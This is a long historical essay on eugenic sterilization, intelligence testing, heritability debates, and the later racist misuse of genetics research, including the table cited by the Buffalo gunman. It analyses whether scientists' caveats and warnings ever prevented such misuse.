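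In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilization law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the nation sometimes asks its best citizens for their lives, so it could ask a lesser sacrifice of those who "sap the strength of the State". He compared sterilization to compulsory vaccination and concluded, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Holmes at least stated his value premise, that the public welfare outweighs a person's claim to have children. Someone could accept everything the state said about the Buck family and still reject that premise. The Court also did not examine the state's factual claims closely.

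By 1931 thirty states had passed compulsory sterilization laws, but they enforced them unevenly. Ludmerer reports fewer than 20,000 operations by January 1935, nearly half of them in California. By the 1970s the total had passed 60,000.

Germany's Law for the Prevention of Hereditarily Diseased Offspring, which Hitler's government adopted in July 1933, worked much faster. It named nine conditions, among them "congenital feeblemindedness", schizophrenia, epilepsy and severe alcoholism. Special courts, each with one judge and two doctors, decided each case and could order forced surgery. Historians estimate that doctors sterilized about 400,000 people under the law by 1945. German eugenicists had studied the American laws, and Heidelberg University gave Laughlin an honorary doctorate in 1936. But Germany had its own eugenics movement, and Prussian officials had drafted a law for voluntary sterilization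 in 1932, so the American laws influenced the German law and provided a useful precedent but were not its origin.

### How much could sterilization achieve?

Many eugenicists believed that a single recessive gene caused feeblemindedness. A recessive gene produces a trait only in people who inherit a copy from both parents. Carriers, who have one copy, don't have the trait but can pass the gene on. In 1917 the British geneticist Reginald Punnett calculated how quickly such a trait would disappear if nobody with it had children.

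Let q be the frequency of the recessive gene, meaning its share of all copies of that gene in the population. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a proportion q² of the population has two copies and shows the trait. A further 2q(1 − q) are carriers. When those with the trait have no children, the remaining parents make up 1 − q² of the population. Only the carriers among them can pass on the recessive gene, and they do so half the time. Its frequency in the next generation is therefore

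q(1 − q) / (1 − q²) = q / (1 + q).

The reciprocal of this is 1/q + 1. Each generation adds 1 to 1/q, so after n generations 1/q equals its starting value plus n.

If one person in 100 has the trait, q is 0.1 and 1/q is 10. Cutting the rate to one in 1,000 means raising 1/q to about 31.6, which takes 22 generations. Cutting it to one in 10,000 means raising 1/q to 100, which takes 90 generations from the same starting point, or well over 2,000 years.

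Progress is slow because sterilization misses carriers. When one person in 10,000 has the trait, about one in 50 is a carrier, and carriers hold 99% of the copies of the gene. Even in 1948, *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics* acknowledged that geneticists could recognize outwardly normal carriers "only very occasionally".

Ronald Fisher, the statistician and geneticist, replied in 1924 that Punnett had asked the wrong question, because the policy could be worthwhile without eliminating the trait, and the largest gains came first. On Punnett's own assumptions, one generation of the policy would reduce the trait from 1 person in 100 to 1 in 121, a fall of 17%. Fisher also doubted that people chose partners without regard to the trait. If feebleminded people tended to have children with each other, more copies of the gene would be in people who showed the trait, and sterilizing them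 would reduce the trait faster.

Fisher's arithmetic was as correct as Punnett's. In a population that stays at one million, the first generation would contain 10,000 people with the trait and the second about 8,300. To prevent some 1,700 cases, the state would have to stop 10,000 people from having children. Neither formula can be used to determine whether that is acceptable. Fisher supported sterilization and thought the reduction was worthwhile. Punnett hoped that geneticists would find a way to detect carriers, which would have extended eugenic control to many more people.

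Both calculations also depended on what counted as feeblemindedness and what caused it. Thomas Hunt Morgan, the leading American geneticist, wrote in 1925 that until someone defined the condition properly, it was "extravagant to pretend to claim" that a single gene produced it. If poor schooling or illness caused many cases, sterilization would prevent fewer cases than Fisher expected.

### Why refuting the statistics did not stop the laws

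Much of the criticism came late or in private. Morgan resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association in 1915 because it claimed more than science could justify, but he gave this reason only in a letter. Allen finds that geneticists published far more criticism after 1925, when the Immigration Act was already law, and argues that their earlier silence led the public to think the field endorsed eugenics.

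Critics who did speak up in time had a message that was harder to explain. Laughlin offered Congress percentages and a rule anyone could follow, that like produces like. Jennings explained that genes and surroundings act together, and he conceded that "nature declines to give clear, definite, and generally valid answers". Mezzano argues that this complexity made the better science less useful for drafting a law. This is plausible, but Jennings's main statistical point was quite simple, and the committee had little interest in it. Johnson told an ally that he had to give two seats to opponents of restriction so that nobody could say the committee was "absolutely packed".

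Many of the critics were also eugenicists. In 1913 David Heron, of Pearson's laboratory, accused the Eugenics Record Office of presenting its data with "extraordinary carelessness". He feared that poor work would discredit eugenics. Such criticism could improve the next study, but it did not address whether the state should decide who may have children.

That idea had supporters across the political spectrum. Pearson was a socialist, as were the British reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who also favored eugenics. In an interview with the World Socialist Web Site (WSWS, 2024), the writer Daniel Okrent says American eugenics began with a progressive ambition to "make better Americans", which slowly turned into making "our kind of Americans". Sweden passed a sterilization law in 1934 under a Social Democratic government, and doctors there sterilized about 63,000 people over the next four decades,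 some of them under pressure or without consent. On the right, the lawyer Madison Grant wanted to preserve what he called the Nordic race, and the Ku Klux Klan in Seattle telegraphed Johnson in favor of the 1890 census. Reformers tended to assume that experts should plan for society's welfare, and nativists that the country should keep its existing ethnic makeup, but both presented the resulting policy as following from the facts of heredity.

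Opponents were just as varied. The Catholic Church condemned sterilization as mutilation, and left-wing British biologists attacked its class bias. One of them, Lancelot Hogben, pointed out that hemophilia ran in Europe's royal families and that nobody had "publicly proposed sterilization as a remedy for defective kingship".

Refuting a claim could defeat a policy only if the policy's supporters had based their position on that claim. Charles Stewart Davison of the American Defense Society backed the 1890 census because it would favor "peoples who are closely related to our basic stocks". Someone with that aim did not need Laughlin's figures, so he had no reason to change his mind when Jennings corrected them. Laughlin came close to admitting this in March 1924, when Representative Samuel Dickstein of New York asked him whether northern European immigrants were more desirable than southern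 and eastern ones. He answered, "Desirability is a matter of policy." He said that he had merely put the facts on record and was not "an advocate for or against any race".

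## How did intelligence tests become political evidence?

Eugenicists wanted to rank people by inborn mental ability, but in 1900 they had no accepted way of measuring it. The test they later adopted came from Paris, where the psychologist Alfred Binet was trying to find schoolchildren who needed special classes. He and his colleague Théodore Simon arranged thirty short tasks in order of difficulty. The first was to follow a lighted match with the eyes, and another early task was to tell chocolate from wood.

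*New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) deals only with a child's present condition. Binet did not ask what had caused it, and he declined to predict whether it would improve. He wrote that his scale did not, strictly speaking, measure intelligence but only ranked children, because intellectual abilities cannot be added together as lengths can. But elsewhere in the article he called the ranking equivalent to a measure for practical purposes, and he believed he had excluded the effects of schooling and reached "natural intelligence". Later testers could therefore cite him in support of larger claims. In 1909, however, he protested against the "brutal pessimism" of people who thought a child's intelligence was fixed, and he recommended exercises to improve it.

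### From a school test to inborn rank

Henry Goddard, who directed research at a New Jersey institution for the feebleminded, brought Binet's scale to the United States in 1908. In 1917 he published test results for immigrants at Ellis Island, classing about four-fifths of his Jewish, Hungarian and Italian subjects and 87% of the Russians as feebleminded. Later writers quoted these figures as his findings about whole nationalities. But Snyderman and Herrnstein point out in *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924* (1983) that Goddard had only 178 subjects, all from steerage, and had first set aside those who seemed obviously normal or obviously feebleminded. He wrote that he was not estimating percentages for any nationality, and he thought poor surroundings were a more likely cause of the low scores than heredity. However, he also wrote that the figures would need only a fairly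 small reduction to fit steerage passengers in general, so he was partly responsible for the misreading.

Lewis Terman of Stanford University published a revised scale in 1916, using about 1,000 California children to set the norms. He also popularized the intelligence quotient, or IQ, which is a child's mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100. A five-year-old who does as well as the average four-year-old has an IQ of 80. The calculation compares a child with others of the same age but does not show why they differ. Terman, a committed eugenicist, believed the differences were mostly inborn.

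### Testing 1.7 million soldiers

After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the psychologist Robert Yerkes led a program that tested more than 1.7 million soldiers. Men who could read English took a test called Alpha, which one examiner could give to 200 men at a time. The others took Beta, which used mazes, pictures and symbols, with instructions in pantomime.

*A Study of American Intelligence* (Brigham, 1923) reprinted the questions. One Alpha problem asked how many men it would take to dig a drain in half a day if four men could dig it in three days (the answer is 24). The "practical judgment" test allowed ninety seconds for sixteen questions, each with three possible answers. One asked why criminals are locked up: to protect society, to get even with them, or to make them work. Brigham admitted that this question would make a good subject for a college debate, but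 the test counted only one answer as correct.

The Army's rules required examiners to send men with low Alpha scores to Beta, and to individually examine those who also did badly on Beta. Brigham conceded that the examiners were too rushed to do this for everyone, though he thought most men ended up with a proper grade. There is some reason to doubt this, because zero was the most common score on six of Alpha's eight parts. A zero could mean that a man was dull, could barely read, or had not understood what to do.

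The Army wanted to pick out officers and the feebleminded quickly, and a rough test could help. In 1920 Yerkes and his colleague Clarence Yoakum warned that the test "was not prepared for civilian use" and was dangerous in inexpert hands. By June 1922 Yerkes was recommending a civilian use himself, in his foreword to Brigham's book on immigration. He wrote that Brigham presented "not theories or opinions but facts".

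### Brigham's reading of the scores

Carl Brigham, an assistant professor at Princeton who had worked on the Army tests, analyzed the results of about 81,000 native-born white men, 12,000 foreign-born men and 23,000 Black men. Immigrants who had lived in the United States for more than twenty years scored the same on average as native-born white men, while recent arrivals scored lower. Either people did better on the tests as they learned English and American habits, or the earlier immigrants had been born more intelligent.

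Brigham argued that language and schooling did not explain why immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher. If they did, he reasoned, scores would rise with years of residence on the written Alpha test but not on the nonverbal Beta test, and they rose on both. But Beta also favored people who were used to American pictures, pencils and timed examinations. Brigham then estimated how much "Nordic", "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" blood each European country contained, though he called himself a novice at this. He concluded that immigrants were becoming less intelligent because fewer of them were Nordic.

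Other researchers had proposed comparing only groups with similar schooling. Brigham called this unsound, since he thought that people with little education had mostly fallen behind because of poor heredity. He was assuming what he needed to prove, because if a lack of schooling is itself a sign of poor heredity, no evidence about schooling can count against a hereditary explanation.

He concluded that the steps to protect American intelligence must be "dictated by science and not by political expediency". But even if every score had measured inborn ability perfectly, someone would still have had to decide that the nation's average score mattered more than the interests of the people the country turned away. The scores also did not support choosing immigrants by nationality. Scores overlapped between groups, so a country that wanted high scorers could have tested each applicant.

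Several psychologists objected at once. Edwin Boring had helped Brigham with the statistics but wrote in April 1923 that psychologists were not ready to recommend legislation and that Brigham was probably wrong. William Bagley showed that recruits' scores rose with the quality of the schools in their home states. Better schooling may explain this, but abler populations might also build better schools. Horace Mann Bond, a Black educator, wrote in a 1924 review reprinted in Facing History's *Challenging Racist Assumptions* that the tests had often turned into propaganda. He also pointed out that Black recruits from some northern states had outscored white recruits from some southern ones.

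Bond did not reject testing itself, since the same tests could be used against racial rankings. Stanford researchers later tested thousands of Chinese American and Japanese American children. According to Palter's *Testing for Race*, white supremacists and organizations that defended immigrants both helped pay for the work.

### Lippmann against Terman

A few months before Brigham's book, the journalist Walter Lippmann made the best-known public attack on the tests in six *New Republic* articles, reprinted online as *Debunking Intelligence Experts* (Lippmann, 1922). The Army psychologists had reported that the average white recruit had a mental age of about thirteen, and popular writers took this as proof that most Americans were unfit for democracy. Lippmann called the claim "nonsense", because the average adult cannot be less intelligent than the average adult.

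Terman replied in December with a heavily sarcastic article, *The Great Conspiracy* (Terman, 1922). He pointed out that psychologists had also given the Army tests to large groups of schoolchildren, and that the average recruit had scored below the average fourteen-year-old. That result is possible, so Lippmann was wrong to call the claim nonsense. But many recruits had left school years before and were out of practice at such tasks, so the comparison did not show that they had the judgment of children.

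The two men also addressed different questions when they argued about time limits. Lippmann wrote that the Army could have had twice as many top-grade "A" men by allowing more time. Terman answered that the scores of 510 men on normal time and on double time had a correlation of 0.965. A correlation that high means the men stayed in nearly the same order, so Terman was right that extra time hardly changed who did best. But their scores could still rise, and Brigham reported that the average on the practical judgment test went from 6.32 to 9.85 with double time. Lippmann was therefore right that the number of men above a fixed mark depended on the time allowed.

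Lippmann used Terman's own data to argue about heredity. The correlation between children's IQ and their families' social standing was 0.43 at ages five to eight and 0.29 at ages twelve to fourteen. Terman had argued that if homes shaped intelligence, the correlation should grow as children spent more years in them. Lippmann replied that it should shrink, because children spend less of their time at home once they go to school. The figures could not show who was right, but later twin studies gave Terman some support, because they usually find that the influence of a shared home fades as children grow up.

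On the point that mattered most for politics, Terman conceded that all testers agreed their tests measured "native ability plus other things", and that nobody yet knew how much the other things counted. Earlier that year he had written in a magazine that recent immigrants from southern and southeastern Europe were "distinctly inferior mentally", and that the country should set a minimum mental standard for immigrants from everywhere. He allowed that southern Europe might have sent mainly its poorer classes.

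Arnold-Forster's *Democracy and Expertise in the Lippmann-Terman Controversy* shows that Lippmann made mistakes about how the Army tests worked. He also agreed with Terman more than he admitted. Both thought the tests could help schools group their pupils. Terman's colleagues were more troubled by his sarcasm, which they thought unscientific. After Lippmann answered him in January 1923, Terman withdrew with a six-sentence letter. He had lost the public argument, but by the end of the decade his tests for schoolchildren were selling hundreds of thousands of copies a year.

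### Did the tests produce the 1924 Immigration Act?

Many historians and critics of testing have blamed the Army results for the national quotas of 1924. The psychologist Leon Kamin made this argument in 1974, and the biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote in 1981 that Congress had "continually" invoked the Army data in its debates.

Snyderman and Herrnstein searched the legislative record of the Immigration Act of 1924 and found very little about intelligence testing. None of the act's 32 sections mentions intelligence or testing, and neither does the House committee's majority or minority report. In more than 600 pages of floor debate, one congressman cited the Army results once, and an opponent of the bill answered him the same day. Harry Laughlin, the House committee's eugenics expert, spent six pages of a 206-page report on natural intelligence. Congress did not call any of the leading testers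 to testify.

The best evidence for Kamin's view was a Senate hearing in February 1923, where Francis Kinnicutt of the Immigration Restriction League praised Brigham's book as the most important ever written on the subject. Kamin quoted the committee's chairman, Senator LeBaron Colt, as saying every member ought to read it. In the fuller exchange, Colt also objected that Athens and Rome were not Nordic and said of the Army tests, "we can not take them as a real test".

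In 1986, the psychologist Steven Gelb and three colleagues replied to Snyderman and Herrnstein that a search of speeches and hearings missed the close ties between testers and the eugenics organizations that lobbied for the law. This is a fair objection, since legislators don't always name what persuaded them. Albert Johnson, the House committee's chairman, belonged to a eugenics committee that had submitted a report saying the Army results had greatly impressed the country. Both sides also had a stake in the answer, since Kamin was attacking intelligence testing and Herrnstein was one of its leading defenders.

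Still, strong evidence suggests that the tests were not a main cause of immigration restriction. Congress had already passed national quotas in 1921, before Brigham wrote his book, and supporters of the 1924 act talked mostly about cheap labor and racial purity. Campaigners used the Army scores, like Laughlin's figures, mainly to justify what they already wanted. An economist writing at Econlib (2011) found Snyderman and Herrnstein convincing. He also thought that people who treat IQ research as a scientific case for restricting immigration are mistaken, so one can accept the research and still reject the policy.

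Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930 in "Intelligence Tests of Immigrant Groups", an article in *Psychological Review*. One reason was that the parts of the Army tests did not all measure the same thing, so adding their scores together and then putting Alpha and Beta on a single scale had produced a number with no clear meaning. He wrote that testers "slide mysteriously" from a score to whatever ability the test is named after. His other reason was that a test in English is fair only to people who have had an equal chance to learn English, which ruled out comparing immigrants with natives. He called his own book "one of the most pretentious" of the racial studies and said it was "without foundation". The national quotas stayed in force until 1965.

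### Jensen and the argument about heritability

Sohasky (2017) argues that race science adapted after the Second World War, and at times lay dormant, rather than retreating as historians have often said. Sohasky presents the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen as part of its return. That history is a reason to be suspicious of Jensen's claims, but we can't tell from it whether he was right.

Arthur Jensen's 1969 article in the *Harvard Educational Review* began, "Compensatory education has been tried and it apparently has failed." Compensatory education meant programs that gave poor children extra teaching. Jensen estimated the heritability of IQ at about 0.8, and he called it a reasonable hypothesis that genes played a strong part in the roughly 15-point gap between the average scores of Black and white Americans.

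Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. It doesn't explain why two populations differ. The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this in 1970 with two handfuls of mixed seed from the same sack. If one handful grows in good soil and the other in poor soil, the difference in average height between the plots is due to the soil, even if all the differences in height within each plot are genetic.

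Defenders of Jensen's hypothesis reply that high heritability still makes a purely environmental gap less likely. IQ scores have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15 points. If environment accounts for 20% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), environmental differences have a standard deviation of √0.2 × 15, or about 6.7 points. For environment alone to produce a 15-point gap, one group's average environment would have to be about 2.2 standard deviations worse than the other's. If heritability is 0.5, the figure falls to 1.4.

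The political scientist James Flynn found gaps this large between generations. Young Dutch men tested for military service in 1982 scored about 20 points higher than those tested thirty years earlier, a change far too fast to be genetic. This shows that environment can produce a gap as large as the one between Black and white Americans, though it does not prove that environment explains that gap.

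Within five days of the first local headlines about Jensen's article, lawyers resisting school integration in Virginia cited it in court, according to William Brazziel, an educator there, who wrote in the same journal. The lawyers proposed to assign children to schools by test score. But Jensen had written that schools should treat children as individuals and not by race.

Whether compensatory education had failed also depended on its goal. In the 1960s, researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan, randomly assigned 123 poor Black children to a preschool program or a comparison group. The program's effect on IQ had faded by about age ten, but at forty the people who had attended earned more and had fewer arrests than the comparison group. The study was small, but someone who cared about adult lives would call the program a success, even though it would be a failure to someone who wanted to raise IQ.

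### *The Bell Curve*

In *The Bell Curve* (1994), Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray argued that intelligence increasingly determined Americans' success. They used a survey that had followed about 12,000 young people. Among white participants, 30% of the lowest-scoring twentieth were poor in 1989, compared with 2% of the highest. They found that test scores predicted poverty better than parents' social standing did. They also thought it highly likely that both genes and environment contributed to racial differences in IQ, but took no position on how much each contributed.

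Other researchers tested these claims. In *Inequality by Design* (1996), six Berkeley sociologists reanalyzed the survey. When they accounted more fully for young people's families, schools and communities, they found that social background mattered at least as much as test scores to whether someone was poor. The survey's test also partly reflected schooling, because participants took it between the ages of about 15 and 23. But studies comparing siblings, who share much of their background, found that the one with the higher score tended to do better. Herrnstein and Murray acknowledged that intelligence usually explained less than 10% of the variation in the outcomes they studied.

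In *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray proposed ending welfare benefits that they believed encouraged poor women to have children, admitting immigrants more for their skills and less for their family ties, and moving some school funding from disadvantaged pupils to gifted ones. Even if IQ predicts poverty exactly as they said, these proposals need separate arguments. Justifying an end to the benefits, for example, would require evidence that this would change who has children, and a value judgment that the expected gain outweighs the harm to the mothers and children who lose support.

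The Marxist writer Fredrik deBoer starts from similar facts in *The Cult of Smart* (2020). He accepts that people differ in academic ability partly for genetic reasons, though he rejects genetic explanations of racial gaps. He concludes that society should guarantee everyone a decent life, however they do at school. This conclusion rests on the premise that nobody deserves to suffer for lacking a talent, which test scores can't establish either.

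### Two statements by experts

In December 1994 the *Wall Street Journal* printed "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement of 25 conclusions by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson. She had invited 131 researchers to sign it, and 52 did, including Jensen. The American Psychological Association appointed a task force of eleven people with differing views, led by Ulric Neisser. It published its own report in 1996.

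The two documents agree that intelligence tests predict success at school and, less strongly, at work, that genes account for a substantial part of individual differences, and that the gap between Black and white averages is not simply the result of biased questions. They differ on the cause of that gap. Gottfredson's statement said that there was no definitive answer but that genes could be involved. The task force found little direct evidence for a genetic explanation and said that nobody knew the cause.

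*Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing* (Snyderman and Rothman, 1987) reported that a majority of the specialists surveyed thought the gap was partly genetic. This is evidence of what those specialists believed, but it doesn't settle the task force's question, which was what the research had shown. In her statement, Gottfredson wrote that the findings "neither dictate nor preclude any particular social policy", because they cannot determine a society's goals.

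### What a score can predict

The task force put the correlation between IQ and school grades at about 0.5. If both follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the pupils in the top half on the test will also be in the top half for grades. Older reviews also put the correlation between test scores and performance at work at about 0.5, but Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to about 0.3 in 2022. At 0.3, about 60% of people in the top half on the test would be in the top half at work. Such a test is useful to an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants but is a weak basis for judging any one of them.

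McClelland (1973) objected that tests predict grades because they resemble schoolwork, and that Binet took many of his tasks from classroom exercises. This limits what the correlation between scores and grades proves about intelligence in general, but a school can still use the tests to predict who will struggle with schoolwork. Boring defended a similarly modest view in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (*New Republic*, 1923). He mentioned competent Army surgeons who had scored low but whose value to the Army nobody questioned.

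Suppose a school can afford one extra teacher and knows every pupil's score. Binet would have assigned the teacher to the children with the lowest scores, while Herrnstein and Murray wanted more spent on those with the highest. Better evidence could show which children would learn more from the extra lessons. But if the strongest pupils would gain the most, the school would still have to choose between producing the largest total gain and helping the children furthest behind.

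## Did scientists' warnings keep their work from being misused?

Binet hedged his claims about intelligence tests when he made them, and Brigham withdrew his after the immigration law had passed, but neither kept the tests out of politics. After the Second World War, scientists issued more organized warnings, first about race in general and later about particular studies.

### UNESCO's two statements on race

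The United Nations asked UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture, to spread "scientific facts designed to remove what is generally known as racial prejudice". It had therefore decided the purpose of the facts before anyone collected them. The Brazilian ethnographer Arthur Ramos picked the panel. Duedahl, in *From Racial Strangers to Ethnic Minorities*, writes that Ramos recruited all of its members from a marginal group of social scientists with a similar view of race. UNESCO blamed the shortage of biologists on Ramos's sudden death and on late withdrawals. In July 1950 it released what it considered the most authoritative statement ever issued on race, according to JTA's *United Nations Scientific Study Repudiates Racial Theory; Condemns Racial Discrimination* (1950).

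UNESCO's *The Race Concept* (1952) reprints the panel's 1950 text, which makes two different arguments for equality. The first is that equality as an ethical principle "in no way depends" on people having equal endowments, so no later discovery about genes could overturn it. The second, at the end of the text, is that biology supports "the ethic of universal brotherhood" because people are born with drives toward cooperation. This second argument needs a premise that biology cannot supply, as does the similar lesson Kropotkin drew from animals.

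Physical anthropologists and geneticists criticized the brotherhood sentence more than any other. They also said no one had proved that races have no inborn mental differences, and they wanted the question left open. Although these critics accepted the main conclusions, some people took their objections as a victory for racism. UNESCO therefore convened twelve physical anthropologists and geneticists in June 1951, choosing critics of the first statement where it could.

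The new panel dropped the reference to universal brotherhood. It wrote that available knowledge gave no basis for believing that groups differed in inborn mental capacity, but that it was "possible, though not proved" that some capacities were more common in one group than in another. It repeated that equal opportunity and equality in law do not depend on people being born with equal abilities.

UNESCO also sent the draft to other scientists and printed their replies. Twenty-three approved it without reservation, four opposed it, and many others wanted changes. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had defended sterilization in the 1920s, was one of the four. He believed that human groups differed profoundly in inborn capacity, yet he concluded that people had to learn to share the planet amicably. The geneticist Curt Stern thought scientists could use the prestige of science to support the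 statement "It is not proven", but he doubted they could use it to defeat wrong ideas with opinions that were still open to dispute. The trouble in 1950 supports his view, because the first panel had claimed too much and given its opponents a valid objection.

In *Spread This Like Wildfire!*, the population geneticist Jedidiah Carlson (2022) judges that the two statements did little to change public opinion about race, particularly in America. It is hard to be sure, because so much else was affecting American opinion at the time.

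### A genetic study and its FAQ

Geneticists have since attached warnings to individual studies. In a genome-wide association study, they look at places where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter and check which letters go with more or less of some outcome. Almost every association they find with behavior is tiny, so they add many together into a polygenic score for each person. People have two copies of each place, one from each parent. Suppose each copy of a letter at one place goes with two extra weeks of schooling, and each copy of a letter at another place goes with one extra week. Someone with two copies of the first letter and one of the second would score five weeks. A real score may cover about a million places.

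In July 2018 James Lee and colleagues published a study of this kind on educational attainment (years of schooling completed). It covered about 1.1 million people of mainly European ancestry and identified 1,271 variants, associated with an average of 1.8 weeks of schooling each. A score built from about a million variants accounted for 11% of the variation in schooling, more than household income (7%) but less than a mother's education (15%). In an American sample, 12% of those in the lowest fifth of scores had graduated from college, compared with 57% in the highest fifth.

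In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a 27-page public document from Lee's research consortium, Benjamin, Cesarini and colleagues explained what the study's results did and did not show. The score left 89% of the variation in schooling unexplained, so it could not accurately predict one person's schooling. They also called it misleading to say that the score measured "innate ability". When they compared siblings, the associations between genetic variants and schooling shrank, probably because parents who carry the same variants tend to earn more or read more to their children.

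Benjamin and colleagues warned that nobody can meaningfully compare the scores of people with different ancestries. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to occur alongside a nearby variant that does, and how reliably they occur together differs between populations. In an earlier study of height, people of European ancestry had the highest scores and people of African ancestry the lowest, with South Asians in between. But the African and European groups were about equally tall, and both were taller than the South Asians.

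When they were asked what policy lessons they drew, they answered, "None whatsoever." They explained that any practical response would be premature, but someone could reply that more research will make it timely. UNESCO's sentence about equality was a stronger safeguard in this respect because it does not depend on the state of the science.

### From a supplementary table to Buffalo

On 14 May 2022 a white supremacist killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He had posted a 180-page document that imitated an academic monograph. One page showed a table based on Lee's study, under a claim that biological factors contributed to a gap in intelligence between European and African populations.

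Carlson traced the table to a post of 15 September 2018 on 4chan, an anonymous message board, less than eight weeks after the study came out. The poster had taken the strongest variants from a supplementary file, used a public database to look up how common each was in European and African populations, and selected those with the largest differences. Someone who can choose among 1,271 variants can build a table that favors either group. Another user then repeated the analysis and put the results into a shareable image. This made the table look like a replicated finding, although both users had followed the same faulty procedure.

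Robbee Wedow, who had worked on the 2018 study, made a related point with Daphne Martschenko and Sam Trejo in *Scientists Must Consider the Risk of Racist Misappropriation of Research*. They wrote that if the study had used a million people of African ancestry, the same exercise could have shown a genetic advantage for Black people.

The FAQ had ruled out this comparison, and the consortium pointed to the relevant answer again after the shooting, adding that "we have more work to do". But the image circulated without the FAQ. In an article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, the philosopher Janet Stemwedel saw no reason to believe that the gunman had read the papers he cited. She thought he had probably collected them from message boards.

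By 2022, users had posted versions of the table on 4chan more than 5,100 times. That is a count of posts, not of people persuaded, and nobody can count the journalists or teachers who dropped a bad argument after reading the FAQ. A fair test would give the FAQ to a random half of the readers of a news story about the study and compare what the two halves believed and shared. The Buffalo case shows only that the warning did not stop people who wanted the comparison.

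### Readers who know the caveats

In *How White nationalists mobilize genetics*, Panofsky, Dasgupta and Iturriaga (2021) studied online communities where white nationalists discuss research and found that some participants understood genetics quite well. This makes misuse harder to prevent than if it came from ignorance.

On the forum Stormfront, a woman worried about a DNA test that suggested her adopted sister had maternal African ancestry. One user dismissed such tests as attempts to prove that race does not exist. Another replied that mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, is a tiny part of the genome and has no effect on skin color. His caveat was sound, and he used it to defend the sister's status as white. *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* summarizes an earlier study of 639 posts about such tests. In 49 of them, the results challenged the user's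 hopes, and other users responded mostly by discussing how to interpret the results.

Panofsky and colleagues also describe a website that lists over 900 articles and essays on "human biodiversity". Papers from leading journals appear there beside white nationalist articles, and the length of the list makes it look as if science overwhelmingly supports racial hierarchy. The anthropologist Jonathan Marks had introduced the phrase in 1995 to argue that race was a poor way to describe human differences. Like "survival of the fittest", the phrase was meant to be clearer, but other people used it in a way its supporters had not intended.

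Some political uses involve no scientific error that a caveat could correct. At a gathering in 2017, white nationalists drank milk to celebrate the ability to digest it in adulthood, a trait that is more common among white people. That difference is real, but it has no bearing on anyone's rights. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Why white supremacists are chugging milk (and why geneticists are alarmed)* reports that the biologist John Novembre began closing his talks with a picture of the milk drinkers.

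### Warnings inside a claim, beside it and years later

The 1951 panel put the words "possible, though not proved" in the same sentence as the claim they qualified. Anyone who quotes the sentence without those words has altered it, and a critic can show this by pointing to the original. Binet put his caveats in separate passages of his article, so a reader could cite the scale and leave them out without altering his text.

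Even a warning inside a claim fails if people are willing to edit the claim. The gunman's profile on a streaming site reportedly displayed a genetics chart from a 2010 paper by Jinchuan Xing and colleagues, in which each dot is a person and nearby dots are genetically similar. Somebody had added a large red title, "The Genetic Reality of Race", and put the paper's real title, about sampling human diversity more uniformly, in much smaller type. *Typological thinking in human genomics research* describes such relabeling as common in online debates about race.

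An FAQ is separate from the claim it explains, so it has room for the height example and the reasons behind each caution, which would never fit into a sentence or a chart. But this also means people can repeat the claim without the FAQ, without having to cut anything. The FAQ mainly helps readers who already want to know whether they have understood the study.

A warning issued years after a claim is published has to reach people who have already used the claim. In the late 1970s the National Front, a British neo-fascist party, cited the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck in pamphlets asserting that races were born unequal in intelligence. In 1978 the biologist Steven Rose called on both men in *Nature* to dissociate themselves from the party, and they did. In 1979 the party praised E. O. Wilson's work on sociobiology, the study of how social behavior evolved, and in 1980 it cited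 John Maynard Smith and Richard Dawkins. They also disowned the party in *Nature*, where Maynard Smith wrote that "nothing in modern evolutionary biology" led to its conclusion that races could not live together.

Carlson calls such responses toothless, and notes that the party's successors went on citing genetics into the twenty-first century. The letters left a clear record that these scientists rejected the party's conclusions. But few people who picked up a National Front pamphlet probably read the correspondence in *Nature*, and the party could always find another scientist to cite. Brigham went further by withdrawing his finding, but he did so six years after the quotas.

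In all of these cases, somebody misused the work. A warning that succeeded may have left nothing to find, so these cases can't show how often warnings fail.

### Proposals and the fear of self-censorship

After the Buffalo shooting, several researchers argued that explaining results carefully was not enough. Wedow and his co-authors noted that American ethics boards are allowed to weigh risks to a study's participants but not to society. Studies that use DNA data without names usually don't need a board's approval. The group suggested that funding agencies require a plan for reducing social risks, and that schools teach genetics in a way that reflects actual human variation. They added that they were "not advocating for academic censorship".

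Carlson wanted scientists to track who was using their research and to hold one another accountable for the results. He also urged them to organize politically, as the anthropologist Franz Boas had. In 1939, Harry Laughlin argued for banning nonwhite immigrants and cutting the budgets of schools that served immigrants' children. In response, Boas disputed his claims, helped organize rallies with teachers' unions and worked with teachers to revise lessons about race. Carlson's essay appeared in a radical left magazine, but a reader can accept his history of the table without sharing his politics.

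The most detailed proposals are in *Wrestling with Social and Behavioral Genomics* (2023), a consensus report from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Its lead author, Michelle Meyer, had helped write the 2018 FAQ. The report recommended FAQs and careful press releases, but it also recommended that researchers state the size of an effect in the paper's abstract, avoid exaggerating it in graphs, define what they mean by a "population", and put caveats in their graphs and tables. Studies that compare racial, ethnic or ancestry groups on sensitive traits would need a compelling justification. All the authors agreed that this required at least a design capable of producing valid results, and some also wanted the expected social benefits to outweigh the risks.

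In *On Nazis who read genetics*, the economist David Hugh-Jones, blogging as wyclif, objected that scientists who subordinate research to politics lose credibility and strengthen the extremists they fear. He suspected that geneticists who call comparisons between ancestral groups impossible really mean that they are difficult and politically unacceptable. His objection is stronger against sweeping denials like the one UNESCO had to revise than against the FAQ, which made a narrower claim about polygenic scores and gave evidence for it.

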